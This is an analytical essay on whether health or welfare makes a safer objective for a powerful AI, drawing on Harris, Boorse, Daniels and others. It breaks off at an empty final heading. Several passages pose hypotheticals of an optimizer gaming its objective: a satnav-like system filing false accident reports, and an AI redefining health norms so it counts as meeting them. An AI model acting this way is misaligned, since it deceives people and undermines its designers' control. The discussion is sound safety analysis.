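# Bounded health targets and open-ended welfare maximization as objectives for AI

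## The comparison between medicine and ethics, and what "bounded" means

An AI system's objective is the standard by which it ranks the possible results of its actions. Two natural candidates for a very capable system are people's health and people's welfare. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, on any theory of what makes a life go well. Health is narrower, and on a common view it has an upper limit, because a person whose organs all work normally is healthy and no treatment can make them healthier. It is far less clear whether welfare has an upper limit. The difference matters for AI because a system that has reached the limit of its objective seems to have nothing left to do, while a system with an open-ended objective can always do more.

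People had already compared health and welfare in an older dispute about whether ethics can be a science. Defenders of a science of ethics often reply to skeptics that well-being can guide morality the way health guides medicine.

### Harris's comparison

The best-known recent version of the comparison comes from Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Harris argues that questions about values are really questions about the well-being of conscious creatures. He reasons that well-being depends on events in the world and states of the brain, so there are facts about it that science can look for. Well-being is hard to define, but Harris replies that physical health is just as hard to define and that nobody can do without the concept. The standard of health may rise as medicine advances, but the difference between a healthy person and a dead one remains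 about as clear as any in science. Harris also doesn't think there must be a single best way to live, just as many different foods can be nourishing even though food is still distinct from poison.

Harris also complains of a double standard between health and morality. If explorers found an unknown tribe in the Amazon, scientists would ask about lifespan, calories and deaths in childbirth rather than assume that its members enjoyed the best possible physical health. But if the tribe sacrificed its firstborn children, Harris thinks many anthropologists would call this a moral code as valid as any other. In a reply to critics published by HuffPost (2010), he asked who would attack medicine by asking how to convince a man dying of gangrene that he was less healthy than his neighbour.

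Harris (2011) draws the comparison most closely in a later essay, *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*. He sorts the objections to his book into three: that science gives no reason to value well-being, that it cannot show a person who cares nothing for well-being to be wrong, and that nobody can define well-being well enough to measure it. He then replaces "well-being" with "health" and "morality" with "medicine" in each, which produces three objections to medicine that hardly anyone would accept. He also gives an example about measurement. A doctor would think it mad if Harris asked for a neurological examination because he could jump only 30 inches. But a professional basketball player who had always jumped 40 inches and could now jump only 30 would have lost a quarter of his ability and would have good reason to worry. The standard of health therefore varies with the person and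 the context, but there are still facts about whether someone meets it.

This argument from parity answers any objection to ethics that would also defeat medicine, but it doesn't answer objections that depend on a difference between health and well-being. Harris doesn't claim more for it than this. He allows that the analogy may not be perfect, but thinks it is good enough to answer these three criticisms.

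The usual objection is that science cannot supply the value that a science of morality starts from. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Morality, Health, and Science*, accepts the comparison with medicine but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Doctors first decide what to call healthy and then use science to bring it about. No experiment could overturn that first decision, so medicine is not solely a science either. Van der Merwe (2025), in *15 Years On*, a retrospective on Harris's book, finds related complaints in Kwame Appiah, Brian Earp and other philosophers. One of them, Marc Champagne, argues in *My Life Gives the Moral Landscape Its Relief* that chemistry can add to the list of poisons, but the judgment that poison should be avoided belongs to ethics. Ryan Born, whose essay won the contest for refutations that Harris ran as *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), argues that medicine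 is hardly conceivable without the value of health, whereas a science of morality could begin without assuming that one ought to maximize well-being, since serious rival theories exist. Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, replies that every science, including physics, takes some values for granted, and that people who talk of good and evil with no thought of well-being are misusing the words. This dispute is about where the value comes from, and it would be the same whether or not there were a limit to how much of the valued thing people could have.

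### The argument from the ceiling

Someone can therefore grant Harris his value premise and still think that the comparison fails elsewhere. Harris writes as though "maximize" applied equally well to health and well-being. In the 2011 essay he asks whether it is unscientific to value health and seek to maximize it, and answers no. Later he asks whether "we" should maximize global health, and says the question sounds strange to him because it invites a timid answer, something like "yes, provided we want everyone to be healthy". Another possible explanation is that people do not ordinarily think of health as something to maximize. A surgeon who sets a broken leg, for example, moves on to the next patient once the bone has healed and the patient can walk.

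In steps, the argument is this:

1. Health is complete at normal functioning. When each part of the body does its typical job at least about as well as is typical for the species, sex and age group, nothing further counts as more health.
2. Welfare and the satisfaction of preferences are never complete. Whatever level people have reached, a higher one is possible.
3. A powerful optimizer carries its objective as far as it will go.
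4. So a target that is safe in medicine becomes unsafe when welfare takes the place of health and a powerful optimizer pursues it.

The definition of normal functioning in the first premise follows the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A reader's comment under *Morality, Health, and Science* describes a measure built on a similar idea. According to the commenter, who had worked on a similar system, Marvin Mundel devised the measure under contract to the US Indian Health Service some time before 1978, and its unit was one member of the population returned to the community's standard of health. This is one man's recollection, but it illustrates the premise. Once everybody is at the standard, the health service can earn no more units unless somebody raises the standard, which the commenter noted was possible.

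The second premise covers both welfare itself and preference targets, which are objectives defined by how far people's preferences are satisfied. Van der Merwe reports that Harris accepts it would be right to sacrifice people to a creature that gained enormously more by devouring them than they lost, which unintentionally gives the premise some support.

A satnav helps explain the third premise. Its objective is the number of minutes to the destination, so it compares the routes on its map and shows the driver the quickest. It may send lorries down a village street, because its objective doesn't include quiet in the village, but the damage is limited because it can only choose among existing roads. Suppose another system had the same objective but more plans to choose from, and could also retime the traffic lights, report false accidents to empty the motorway, or stop other people's cars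 from starting. Some of these plans would save minutes, and a system that always takes the plan with the best score would take them. Such a system is a powerful optimizer, meaning an agent that can search a very wide range of plans and carry out the one that scores highest on its objective.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, sets out an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for expecting advanced AI to act as if it maximized expected utility. An agent maximizes expected utility if it weights the score, or utility, of each possible result of an action by its probability, adds these up, and takes the action with the highest sum. According to the argument, someone could offer an agent that doesn't decide this way a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Advanced systems would presumably avoid such losses, so we should expect them to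 act as if they maximized expected utility. Even if the argument works, it concerns only how an agent chooses, not what its utility function is. That function could assign one point if the patient is healthy and nothing otherwise. So the third premise doesn't support the second, and anyone defending both has to argue for each separately.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that a strict maximizer might not work at all. A system that judged every consideration by a single imposed utility function would have to evaluate an explosively growing number of possible sequences of steps. It would also be less creative and adaptive, because it would rule out in advance whole lines of thought that do not directly serve the utility measure. The paper therefore considers it astronomically unlikely that such a system would achieve all the sweeping goals, such as power or the removal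 of obstacles, that might make it dangerous. If so, real systems only partly approach the ideal described by the third premise. This weakens the premise only somewhat, because the souped-up satnav does not need to examine every possible plan before it stumbles on the traffic lights. The same paper also warns that imposed utility maximization invites "nightmare scenarios" like that of King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for.

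The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises. One missing premise is that the far end of the welfare scale is dangerous, which Harris would deny. He imagines a button that makes everyone a little more creative, compassionate and fulfilled, with no bad effects now or later, and he cannot see what motive anyone could have for not pressing it. An AI that raised everyone's well-being without harming anyone would be pressing that button repeatedly. The danger must therefore have another source. The AI's score may be only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stops tracking welfare at the extremes. Or the score may add up welfare across people, so that a large gain for some outweighs the ruin of others. Harris also sees no need to add an obligation to maximize the well-being of all conscious creatures, and prefers to call ethics a navigation problem. The argument is a problem for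 him mainly if someone gives a machine his standard for comparing outcomes as a quantity to increase without limit.

The other missing step is that an optimizer that has achieved its objective will stop, or at least do nothing drastic. People who find this obvious tend to say that health is a bounded objective and welfare an unbounded one. But "bounded" has at least four meanings in this discussion, and they are not equally reassuring.

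### Four things that "bounded" can mean

Blood sugar is a convenient example because both too much and too little are harmful. Let *g* be a patient's reading in millimoles per litre, and suppose the healthy range is 4 to 7. (The figures in this example are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not clinical limits.) The patient arrives with a reading of 15.

An objective is bounded, in the strict sense, if its score cannot exceed some finite value, whether or not anything can reach that value. For example, a clinic that cared only about lowering a patient's blood sugar reading, *g*, might use the score 1/(1 + *g*). This score never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when *g* is zero, which no living patient's reading is.

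A satiable objective can be completely met, after which further improvement doesn't count. The clinic could set such an objective by giving 1 point if the reading is 7 or lower and 0 points otherwise. A patient at 5 would then earn the same 1 point as a patient at 7.

A homeostatic target is a range to stay within, and both too little and too much count as failure. Here the score could be 0 for any value from 4 to 7, and minus the distance to the nearest end of the range for any value outside it.

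| Score | *g* = 15 | *g* = 7 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite maximum: 1/(1 + *g*) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Satiable: 1 if *g* is at most 7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Homeostatic: minus the distance to the range 4–7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last column shows a reading of 2, which is a medical emergency. On the score with a finite maximum, it is the best result of the four. On the satiable score, it is as good as a reading of 5, so a system that used this score would have no reason to cause or avoid it. Only the homeostatic score penalizes it. All three scores have a finite maximum, so anyone could truthfully call all three bounded.

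Satisficing has no row in the table because it is a rule for choosing and can be used with any score. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) summarizes his idea as follows: agents lack the resources to compute the true optimum, so they stop searching once they find an action that is good enough. Suppose the clinic keeps the score 1/(1 + *g*), accepts anything that scores at least 0.12, and considers three drugs in turn, which would bring the patient's *g* to 9, 6 and 2. The first scores 0.10 and fails. The second scores 0.14, so the doctor prescribes it without looking at the third. A maximizer would have compared all three and chosen the third, with disastrous results. But the protection depends on the order, because satisficing accepts *any* option that meets the threshold, including an extreme one. If the third drug had been first on the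 list, the satisficing doctor would have prescribed it, since it scores 0.33.

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* departs from Simon's description by counting computation as a loss in the agent's utility, so that the agent stops planning when further planning would lower its utility overall. The agent is still maximizing, and it will plan for a long time if computation reduces its utility only slightly.

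A satisficer needs only a certain expected score, whereas an agent with a satiable score still looks for the best action available, even though there is a limit on how much any outcome can be worth to it. People often confuse the two, which look alike when everything goes to plan. Stuart Armstrong (2011) illustrates the difference in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. In his example, a satisficer gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9 units of *expected* utility. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because nine tenths of ten is nine. Armstrong points out that an agent whose utility itself stops rising at some number of paperclips is instead a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It has no use for extra paperclips, but it may obsessively recount the ones it has, since each recount makes it a little surer of the number.

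The gap between having a maximum and being able to reach it deserves some algebra. Let *x* be the amount of some good, which can grow without limit, and let the score be

1 − 1/(1 + *x*).

With one unit of the good the score is 0.5. With 9 units it is 0.9, and with 99 units 0.99. It never gets to 1. The step from *x* to *x* + 1 adds 1/((1 + *x*)(2 + *x*)), which becomes tiny as *x* grows and is always more than nothing. So the objective is bounded and nobody can ever completely meet it. (The clinic's score is the same curve in disguise: put *x* = 1/*g* and the formula becomes 1/(1 + *g*).)

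The bound changes how an agent ranks gambles, but not how it ranks certain outcomes. More of the good always scores higher, so the agent ranks certain outcomes exactly as it would if its score were simply *x*. Suppose, though, that it must choose between 9 units for certain and a coin toss for 99 units or none. Scored by *x*, the toss is worth 49.5 on average and beats the certain 9. Scored by the formula, the toss is worth 0.495 on average and loses to the certain option, which scores 0.9. A finite maximum of this sort makes an agent cautious about long shots, which may be desirable, but the agent is just as willing to take more when it can do so safely.

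Shrinking gains do not by themselves make an agent stop. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, makes the comparison with an exam marked out of a hundred. Future gains can never total more than the marks not yet earned, so if there are infinitely many gains, they must shrink towards zero. The paper calls this strict diminishing returns, which is a little too strong. A student can gain two marks in the first week and ten in the second, and the ceiling only ensures that the gains shrink towards zero eventually. An agent that compares plans by score alone will still pursue a gain of a millionth of a mark unless effort is penalised or it has a rule for stopping.

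Homeostatic objectives have a stronger property when they reward the agent for bringing things back towards the range, because the agent's total reward is then capped. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes an artificial agent with three needs, each with a level from 0 (satisfied) to 1. The agent's drive *D* is the sum of the squares of these levels, and its reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate drives cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. A drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed the starting drive. If each need starts at 0.5, the cap is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

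The blood sugar example works the same way if the drive is the distance to the healthy range. At 15 the drive is 8. Treatment that brings the patient to 9 earns a reward of 6, and further treatment that brings the patient to 6 earns the remaining 2. Lowering the reading further to 2 would lose 2. Letting it climb back to 15 and curing the patient again brings no net reward, because the climb loses exactly as much as the second cure earns. The needs of Metoyer's agent cannot fall below zero, so it can never have too much relief, whereas a score for blood sugar must also penalize readings that are too low.

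Normal functioning is satiable, as the first premise requires, because it means functioning only "at least about as well as is typical". Many of the individual quantities that doctors monitor are homeostatic, meaning that the body keeps them within a range. The second premise is that welfare is not satiable, which could be true even if welfare had a finite maximum, because that maximum might never be reached. Harris expects the question of what constitutes well-being to have "a finite range of answers", and he pictures the best lives as peaks on a landscape. People might be able to reach such a peak, but it lies at the limit of what is possible, while most people already function normally for much of their lives. An agent aiming for a peak therefore has much more to do than one aiming for normal functioning.

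Defenders of the argument hold that health can be complete but welfare cannot, and that the comparison between medicine and ethics fails for this reason once a powerful optimizer pursues the target. Some critics reply that health has no fixed upper limit either, because people expect more of a healthy body as medicine learns to do more. Others reply that welfare can have an upper limit, if designers or philosophers settle on a level at which a life goes well enough. A further objection is that limiting the target does not restrain a powerful optimizer at all, because the optimizer can always make success a little more certain. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, explains this with the example of painting a single car pink.

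## Health as normal functioning, and the line between treatment and enhancement

The claim that health is complete at normal functioning depends on how health is defined. Medical writers traditionally describe health as the absence of disease, which explains little without a definition of disease. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) defines a disease as an internal state in which some part of the body falls short of what such parts typically do. He uses "disease" broadly, as medical reference books do when they list broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning along with malaria. He points out that if injuries did not count, a dead person could be perfectly healthy. On his account, known as the biostatistical theory, biology can determine whether people are healthy without anyone deciding what is good for them.

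### The biostatistical theory

A doctor judging whether an eight-year-old girl is healthy has to compare her with other people. Boorse calls the comparison group the reference class and defines it as an age group of one sex of one species. It has to be this narrow because what bodies typically do varies with age and sex. For instance, being unable to walk is normal for a baby but not for an adult.

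The comparison concerns functions. On this theory, a function of a part is a contribution it typically makes, in the reference class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. A heart makes a noise as it pumps blood, but only the pumping is a function, because only the pumping helps keep its owner alive. A single lucky accident is also not enough, because the contribution must be typical. If a squirrel's tail got stuck in a crack and kept it from running under a car, protection from cars would still not be a function of squirrels' tails.

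Health is then the readiness of every part to perform all its functions, when they are typically needed, with at least typical efficiency. The word "readiness" covers people whose circumstances hide a defect. A haemophiliac who is never cut still has a disease, because his blood would not clot properly if he were. "Typical efficiency" means a level within or above some central region of the distribution in the reference class, and any internal state that brings a function below that region is a disease. Boorse admits that the exact lower edge of the region is a matter of convention, but he thinks this seldom matters, since most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

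He adds a clause for harms that nearly everyone suffers. If a whole population breathes polluted air, irritated lungs become typical and would count as healthy under the definition so far. So he also counts as disease any limit on functional ability that environmental agents cause. Some cases remain awkward, including minor deformities and the decline of old age.

The words "or above" put a ceiling on health. Boorse includes them so that a long-distance runner's unusual heart does not count as a disease, but on his theory it does not count as extra health either. Suppose hearts in some reference class have an average efficiency of 100, on an invented scale, and the typical region begins at 80. A patient at 60 has a disease. A treatment that brings her to 85 cures her, and one that brought her to 130 would make her no healthier than that, so health in this sense is a satiable objective.

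The satiable score for blood sugar did not account for dangerously low readings. The biostatistical theory avoids that mistake by measuring how well a part does its job rather than how much it produces. The thyroid gland's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs, so an overactive gland and an underactive one both perform it badly. The gland cannot perform this function too well, so its efficiency has only a lower limit, even though the hormone level can be too high or too low. *Health and Functional Efficiency* (Hausman 2014) gives a normal range of 0.8 to 1.8 micrograms per litre for T3, one of the gland's hormones.

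Boorse grants that temperature, acidity and many other variables must stay within narrow limits, but he does not identify health with homeostasis in general. Seeing, walking, growing and having children all upset the body's equilibrium. If someone objects that these activities ultimately serve to restore equilibrium, he replies that it is at least as true that the body maintains equilibrium in order to make them possible. Deafness and sterility are diseases, and it doesn't help to describe them as failures to keep something constant, so an AI that kept every variable in the blood steady could still leave deafness untreated.

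### Missing abilities and superior ones

People would be better off with many abilities they lack, and if every such lack were a disease, health would have no upper limit. Boorse avoids this by judging health against what is typical of the species. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots. The inability to regrow a severed limb is not, because humans do not regrow limbs, although a lost leg may well be the greater misfortune. If humans typically regrew limbs, a person who could not would count as diseased. Similarly, someone whose eyes work unusually badly in the dark has night blindness, but nobody has it merely because cats see better. A healthy person has to make insulin but not vitamin C. Colour blindness is a disease and the inability to smell carbon monoxide is not, though Boorse thinks the second probably kills more people each year.

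The case for the theory rests largely on how well it fits the conditions that medicine lists as diseases. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt had argued that textbooks include conditions for different reasons. Rabies is probably there because it is unpleasant and fatal, and vitiligo, a loss of pigment in patches of skin, because it is somewhat ugly. Boorse answers that both are included because they involve a failure of biological function. The pigment absorbs ultraviolet light, so skin without it fails to perform a function, as does the nervous system of a person with rabies. He adds that accounts that tie disease to changing human goals cannot predict which conditions medicine will list.

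On a scale of welfare the distinction between clotting and regrowing legs would disappear, because both abilities do people good. An AI with welfare as its objective would therefore have a reason to give everyone a cat's night vision, if it could do so safely. An AI whose objective was health, in the biostatistical sense, would have none. (Some writers use "positive health" for excellence beyond the absence of disease, but Boorse regards this as a name for several rival ideals.)

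### Nobody is perfectly healthy

Health has a ceiling on this theory, but no living person has reached it. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) repeats his earlier statements that a human being free of all pathology is "nonexistent" and that even one dead cell is a trivial example of pathology. He now uses the term "pathological condition" instead of "disease", and defines it as a part's statistically subnormal ability to perform its biological function, relative to species, sex and age.

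Boorse's opponent, Jerome Wakefield, holds that a disorder must also harm the person who has it, and that someone with a diseased part may still be completely healthy. Boorse argues that medical usage makes no such distinction, because a person with a diseased lung has a lung disease and so is not completely healthy. He gives the example of emphysema, in which the walls of the lung's small air spaces break down. By the pathologists' definition, as many as half the population have it, mostly without symptoms. A US survey found only 18 cases per 1,000, because it counted only people who had heard the diagnosis from a health worker.

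This dispute affects how much work a health objective would leave for an AI. If complete health means no pathology at any level, the objective can be met by definition but is endless in practice, since cells die all the time. The surgeon who moves on when the patient can walk uses a looser standard, which Boorse's 1977 paper calls practical health, roughly the absence of treatable illness. Many people meet this standard, but whether an illness is treatable depends on what medicine can do. The argument from the ceiling needs a standard that is both fixed by biology and within people's reach, and neither notion of health obviously meets both conditions.

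### From a definition to a norm of "enough"

Boorse's biostatistical theory is only an account of what health is. It contains a threshold, but it does not include the satisficing rule that doctors should make people healthy enough and then stop. In his view, judging that something is a disease neither implies nor follows from judging that someone needs treatment. Doctors already treat conditions that are not diseases, as when they prescribe contraceptives, and a disease can be worth having, as cowpox would be in a smallpox epidemic. He says that values become relevant when people ask how far they ought to pursue health. A surgeon could accept his whole theory and still offer everyone a cat's night vision, although the theory would not count this as a cure.

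A norm of "enough" also needs a reason for bringing people up to normal functioning, and a claim that this reason runs out once they are there. Suppose that three treatments, equal in cost and risk, would bring the patient with the weak heart to 85, 100 and 130. If the reason for treating her runs out at 80, it gives no grounds for preferring 130 to 85, but it does not rule out 130. Ruling it out would take a separate rule against going past the norm, or a penalty that grows with the distance beyond it.

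In 1985, the American philosopher Norman Daniels extended John Rawls's theory of justice to health care. The theory includes a principle of fair equality of opportunity, but Rawls had assumed for simplicity that everyone was healthy. Daniels argued that disease narrows a person's opportunities, so a society that owes its members fair opportunity also owes them health care. *Normal Functioning and the Treatment/Enhancement Distinction* (2014) points out that his model also limits what medicine has to provide, because it focuses on states that deviate from normal human function.

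The treatment–enhancement distinction marks this limit. In *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), Daniels defines treatments as services meant to prevent, cure or ease conditions "that we view as diseases or disabilities". Enhancements improve a condition that we view as a normal function or feature of our species. The phrase "we view as" makes this definition looser than the biostatistical theory, in which biology determines what counts as disease. *Ethical Issues in Enhancement*, an editorial in the same journal issue, uses breast surgery as an example. A woman who has lost a breast may have it reconstructed, but breast augmentation does not count as medically necessary, even though it may benefit the woman who has it.

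Age complicates the idea of a fair share of opportunity, because old people have fewer years and fewer careers ahead of them whatever doctors do. In *Justice between Age Groups*, Daniels therefore measures opportunity relative to age, which he thinks answers the charge that his approach is biased. The biostatistical theory similarly compares people only with others in their age group.

Daniels's limit applies to what people can claim from others. His argument from opportunity still allows patients to buy enhancements and doctors to provide them. A health service that accepts the limit usually has other reasons to stop there, such as a fixed budget and a queue of patients. An AI with ample resources might not have those reasons, so its designers would have to prohibit it from going beyond what it owes people.

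### Two short boys

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* says the distinction between treatment and enhancement is logically clear, but its proper use and moral weight are debated. Much of that debate concerns growth hormone. The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* compares two short boys, Nate and Carl. Nate's body makes too little growth hormone, while Carl makes a normal amount and is short because his parents are. Neither boy is responsible for his height. Both can expect the same taunts at school and trouble finding dates, and either could reasonably want the hormone.

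The biostatistical theory still distinguishes Nate from Carl. Boorse observes that shortness may harm a person's quality of life far more than a minor allergy does, yet the allergy is a disease and ordinary shortness is not. He also describes two men who are equally unable to lift a heavy weight. One was never very strong, and the other is a strong man weakened by Addison's disease. Only the second man's adrenal glands work below the norm, secreting too little hormone. Nate resembles the man with Addison's disease and Carl resembles the man who was never strong, so on Daniels's view Nate has a claim to treatment and Carl does not. *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* describes a scheme in which medical necessity depends on a condition's medical cause, not on how much suffering it brings.

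The boys are, by stipulation, equally badly off. If the hormone worked equally well for each, an objective that counted only their welfare would require treating both or neither. Anyone who thinks Nate has the stronger claim must therefore think something besides welfare matters. According to The New Atlantis, many bioethicists do not think his claim is stronger. The magazine quotes *From Chance to Choice*, in which Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Daniel Wikler and Daniels himself write that there is something "morally arbitrary" about addressing the disadvantages of disease while ignoring those of normal but unlucky endowments.

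Yet *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2011) reports that the same book also defends the moral significance of the distinction, using a "normal function model" of equal opportunity. The two positions are compatible if the line only divides up responsibilities. A society might owe Carl protection from bullies, and from employers who prefer tall men, without owing him injections. But anyone who defends the line this way concedes that Carl's disadvantage is no less real for falling on the enhancement side.

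Nate's treatment would also have a stopping point, because his doctors would be trying to replace the hormone his body fails to make and could use normal functioning to judge whether they had done so. Carl already meets that standard, and no fact about his glands settles how tall is tall enough. The hormone might well make him taller. Relias Media's *HGH Therapy in Normal but Short Children* summarizes a 1999 study by Hintz and colleagues of 121 children who were below the third percentile for height, grew slowly and showed no hormone deficiency. They received the hormone for two to ten years, and it raised their adult height above the predicted level. Since the hormone can work in children with or without a deficiency, doctors cannot use its effectiveness to distinguish treatment from enhancement.

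In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for healthy children whose shortness has no defined cause. Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly (2007) quoted Paul Kaplowitz, a Washington doctor, as saying that many people considered the treatment cosmetic and that he told such families it was not an appropriate use. The Merck Manuals attribute the continuing controversy to the treatment's risks and side effects, and to disagreement about whether short stature is a disease.

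Height percentiles do not provide a stopping point either, because three in every hundred children are below the third percentile of their own generation, however tall that generation is. If doctors treated everyone below it and kept redrawing the chart from current heights, there would always be more children to treat. Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly also quoted a warning of "a kind of hormonal arms race".

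### Where the line falls, and who draws it

The biostatistical theory would have the same trouble if being below typical efficiency meant being in the lowest few per cent. Hausman, who is broadly sympathetic to the theory, argues that this is a misreading and that what matters is how far a function falls below the median. Suppose five people's hearts score 50, 90, 95, 100 and 105. If the lowest fifth always count as diseased, raising the person at 50 to 95 means that the person at 90 now counts as diseased. If disease means being more than 20 points below the median of 95, one person is diseased before treatment and nobody is afterwards. The original 1977 wording supports Hausman's reading, since it refers to a distance below the population mean. This matters for the argument from the ceiling, because a whole population can be healthy at once only if disease depends on how far below typical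 a function falls.

But Hausman also weakens the case for a ceiling on health. He thinks the line between healthy and pathological matters less than comparisons of efficiency. He calls one set of capacities more efficient than another if it makes a bodily system more likely to achieve its goal. He imagines George, whose hip hurts too much to walk more than a couple of blocks, and Peter, who can walk for miles but cannot jog. Peter's hip is healthier than George's, and for theoretical purposes it hardly matters whether either hip counts as diseased. A more efficient system is healthier wherever the line falls, so a runner's heart at 130 would be healthier than an ordinary one at 85.

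An AI that took this scale as its objective would have a reason to keep going past normal functioning, whereas an AI that aimed only to reach the line would not. Some scales have a maximum. Teeth, for example, can at best be entirely free of decay, and Hausman defines healthy teeth by that maximum, which is readily attainable, even where few people reach it. The scale for hearts has no obvious end, since a heart could always be a little more reliable. Anyone who defends normal functioning as a ceiling therefore has to explain why the proper target is the line rather than the underlying scale. Daniels's argument from opportunity offers one answer, based on justice rather than biology.

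Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues against the claim that biology alone separates health from disease. Suppose that men of fifty have an average liver score of 100, that disease begins below 70, and that unusually heavy drinkers average 60. The example of the drinkers is Kingma's, but the figures are invented. A drinker who scores 60 has a disease if he is compared with all men of his age, but is typical if he is compared with other heavy drinkers. The theory gives sensible results only because it allows classes based on age and sex and excludes classes based on drinking. Justifying that exclusion on the grounds that heavy drinkers have diseased livers would be circular, because disease is what the theory is meant to define.

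Boorse requires a reference class to be "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma tests each part of the phrase. If "natural" means common, the definition excludes queen bees, which are rare but surely a proper class, and includes short-sighted people. Requiring uniformity does not solve the problem, since people with a given genetic syndrome can be strikingly alike. Defining design by genes fails too, because Huntington's disease is also genetic. Anyone who appeals to natural selection would have to explain why sickle-cell anaemia is still a disease, even though selection maintains it.

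Kingma's main example is a rival theory that is identical to Boorse's except that it adds sexual orientation to the reference classes. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function. Boorse accepts this result but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. The rival theory instead classifies homosexuality as healthy. Kingma argues that no empirical fact favours one theory over the other, so anyone who chooses between them has already decided whether homosexuality is a disease.

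Kingma expects Boorse to reply as he did in 1997 to a similar complaint about his choice of biological goals. He wrote then that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgment, but that this does not make the concepts of wood and concrete evaluative. He would likewise say that the concept of health involves these particular reference classes, and that a discipline that used others would be studying something else. Kingma accepts this reply but thinks it gives up the theory's main appeal. Once somebody has chosen the classes, the theory can sort conditions without further value judgments, but it cannot show that those classes are the right ones.

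She seems to be right about contested cases. Her objection does less damage to the idea of a ceiling, because a threshold exists whichever classes people choose, and pancreatitis is a disease on any choice that doctors would take seriously. But the height of the ceiling would depend on that choice, so the designers of a health objective could not derive it from biology alone. They would also have to stop the AI from choosing the classes, since it could then meet the norm by changing it.

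Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, keeps an upper limit on health but does not use a reference class to set it. In his example, a person with social anxiety disorder becomes steadily better at dealing with others. At first she becomes healthier, but past a certain threshold she is only enhancing an ability. He does not think that comparison with other people can fix the threshold, because an epidemic or a pervasive toxin could impair nearly everyone and so make impairment typical. (The clause about environmental agents in the 1977 theory already covers many such cases.) He proposes instead to use the person's own "design state", in which every part that can work well or badly is in full working order. Someone is completely healthy if she has at least the abilities she would have in that state. Carl's height would presumably belong to his design, and Nate's would depart from his.

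For Hundertmark, what counts as full working order depends on the features for which natural selection and similar processes favoured each part. The ceiling therefore doesn't change with fashion or with how healthy other people are. Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for this view because selection favoured the gene that causes it. He could answer that selection favoured people with one copy of the gene, who resist malaria, and not the anaemia of people with two. It is harder to say how reliable a heart has to be. Selection presumably favoured hearts of varying reliability, so the problem of how much is enough arises again for a single organ.

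Some researchers hold that major depression involves no dysfunction. On Hundertmark's view, if a depressed patient's traits are all fully functional, she is healthy and relieving her depression counts as enhancement. He accepts this uncomfortable consequence but considers such a case unlikely in practice, since insomnia and suicidal thoughts may well be signs of dysfunction even where sadness is a normal reaction to loss. Whether such cases exist is an empirical question, and if they do, an AI whose only objective was health in his sense would have no reason to relieve these patients' depression.

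## The case that welfare and preference targets have no stopping point

Hundertmark's imagined patient would be better off without her depression even if every part of her worked as it should. A doctor who wants to relieve it for the sake of her health therefore needs a wider idea of health than normal functioning. Writers on medicine call this positive health, and the best-known version is the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete well-being. Boorse explains how positive health differs from the absence of disease in the last part of his 1977 paper. He was writing about doctors, but most of his points also apply to welfare.

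### Three views of positive health

Preventive medicine, like treatment, aims at the absence of disease, so it is not an example of positive health. A doctor who vaccinates a child against measles is only acting earlier than one who treats it. The aim changes only when doctors try to maximize people's quality of life or develop their full potential. Boorse distinguishes three views of what positive health would mean.

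On the individual-potential view, people reach ideal health by fully developing their own natural capacities. A woman who takes up running becomes healthier as she improves, even if she never approaches Olympic standard. On the species-potential view, only absolute performance counts, so Olympic athletes are the best models of health, whatever their natural gifts. On the unlimited view, every gain in functional ability is a gain in health, even if no human has ever had the ability. Boorse's example is the Bionic Woman, a television heroine with mechanical limbs and a mechanical ear, who would be healthier than normal people. Having a cat's night vision would also make a person healthier.

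On the individual-potential view, which sounds the most moderate, someone born blind could be ideally healthy if she developed every capacity she has, even though she would still have a disease. Boorse concludes that the view cannot serve as a general account of health.

Unlike the absence of disease, these ideals have no limit and no single direction of progress, and they require somebody to choose between values.

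Boorse argues that positive health seems to have no limit in principle. It is unclear how strong or intelligent a person could become, and even less clear what new functions engineers might add. Nobody is entirely free of pathology, but people can at least say what that would be, whereas the idea of perfect positive health does not seem to make sense. He adds that this may not be true on the individual-potential view, presumably because a person's natural gifts are limited.

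Improvement also has no single direction. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their genes allow, or both the best boxer and the best pianist. Boorse quotes the writer Anthony Smith, who says that champion marathon runners are short and thin, that champion weightlifters have short arms and legs, and that Michelangelo's David would have had no hope in any race longer than a medium sprint.

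Somebody therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. If the goal is the absence of disease, values affect only how far people pursue it, but nobody can say what would count as an improvement in positive health until they have chosen a kind of life to aim for. Boorse calls such ideals "not discoverable, but only advocable".

### Convergence and divergence

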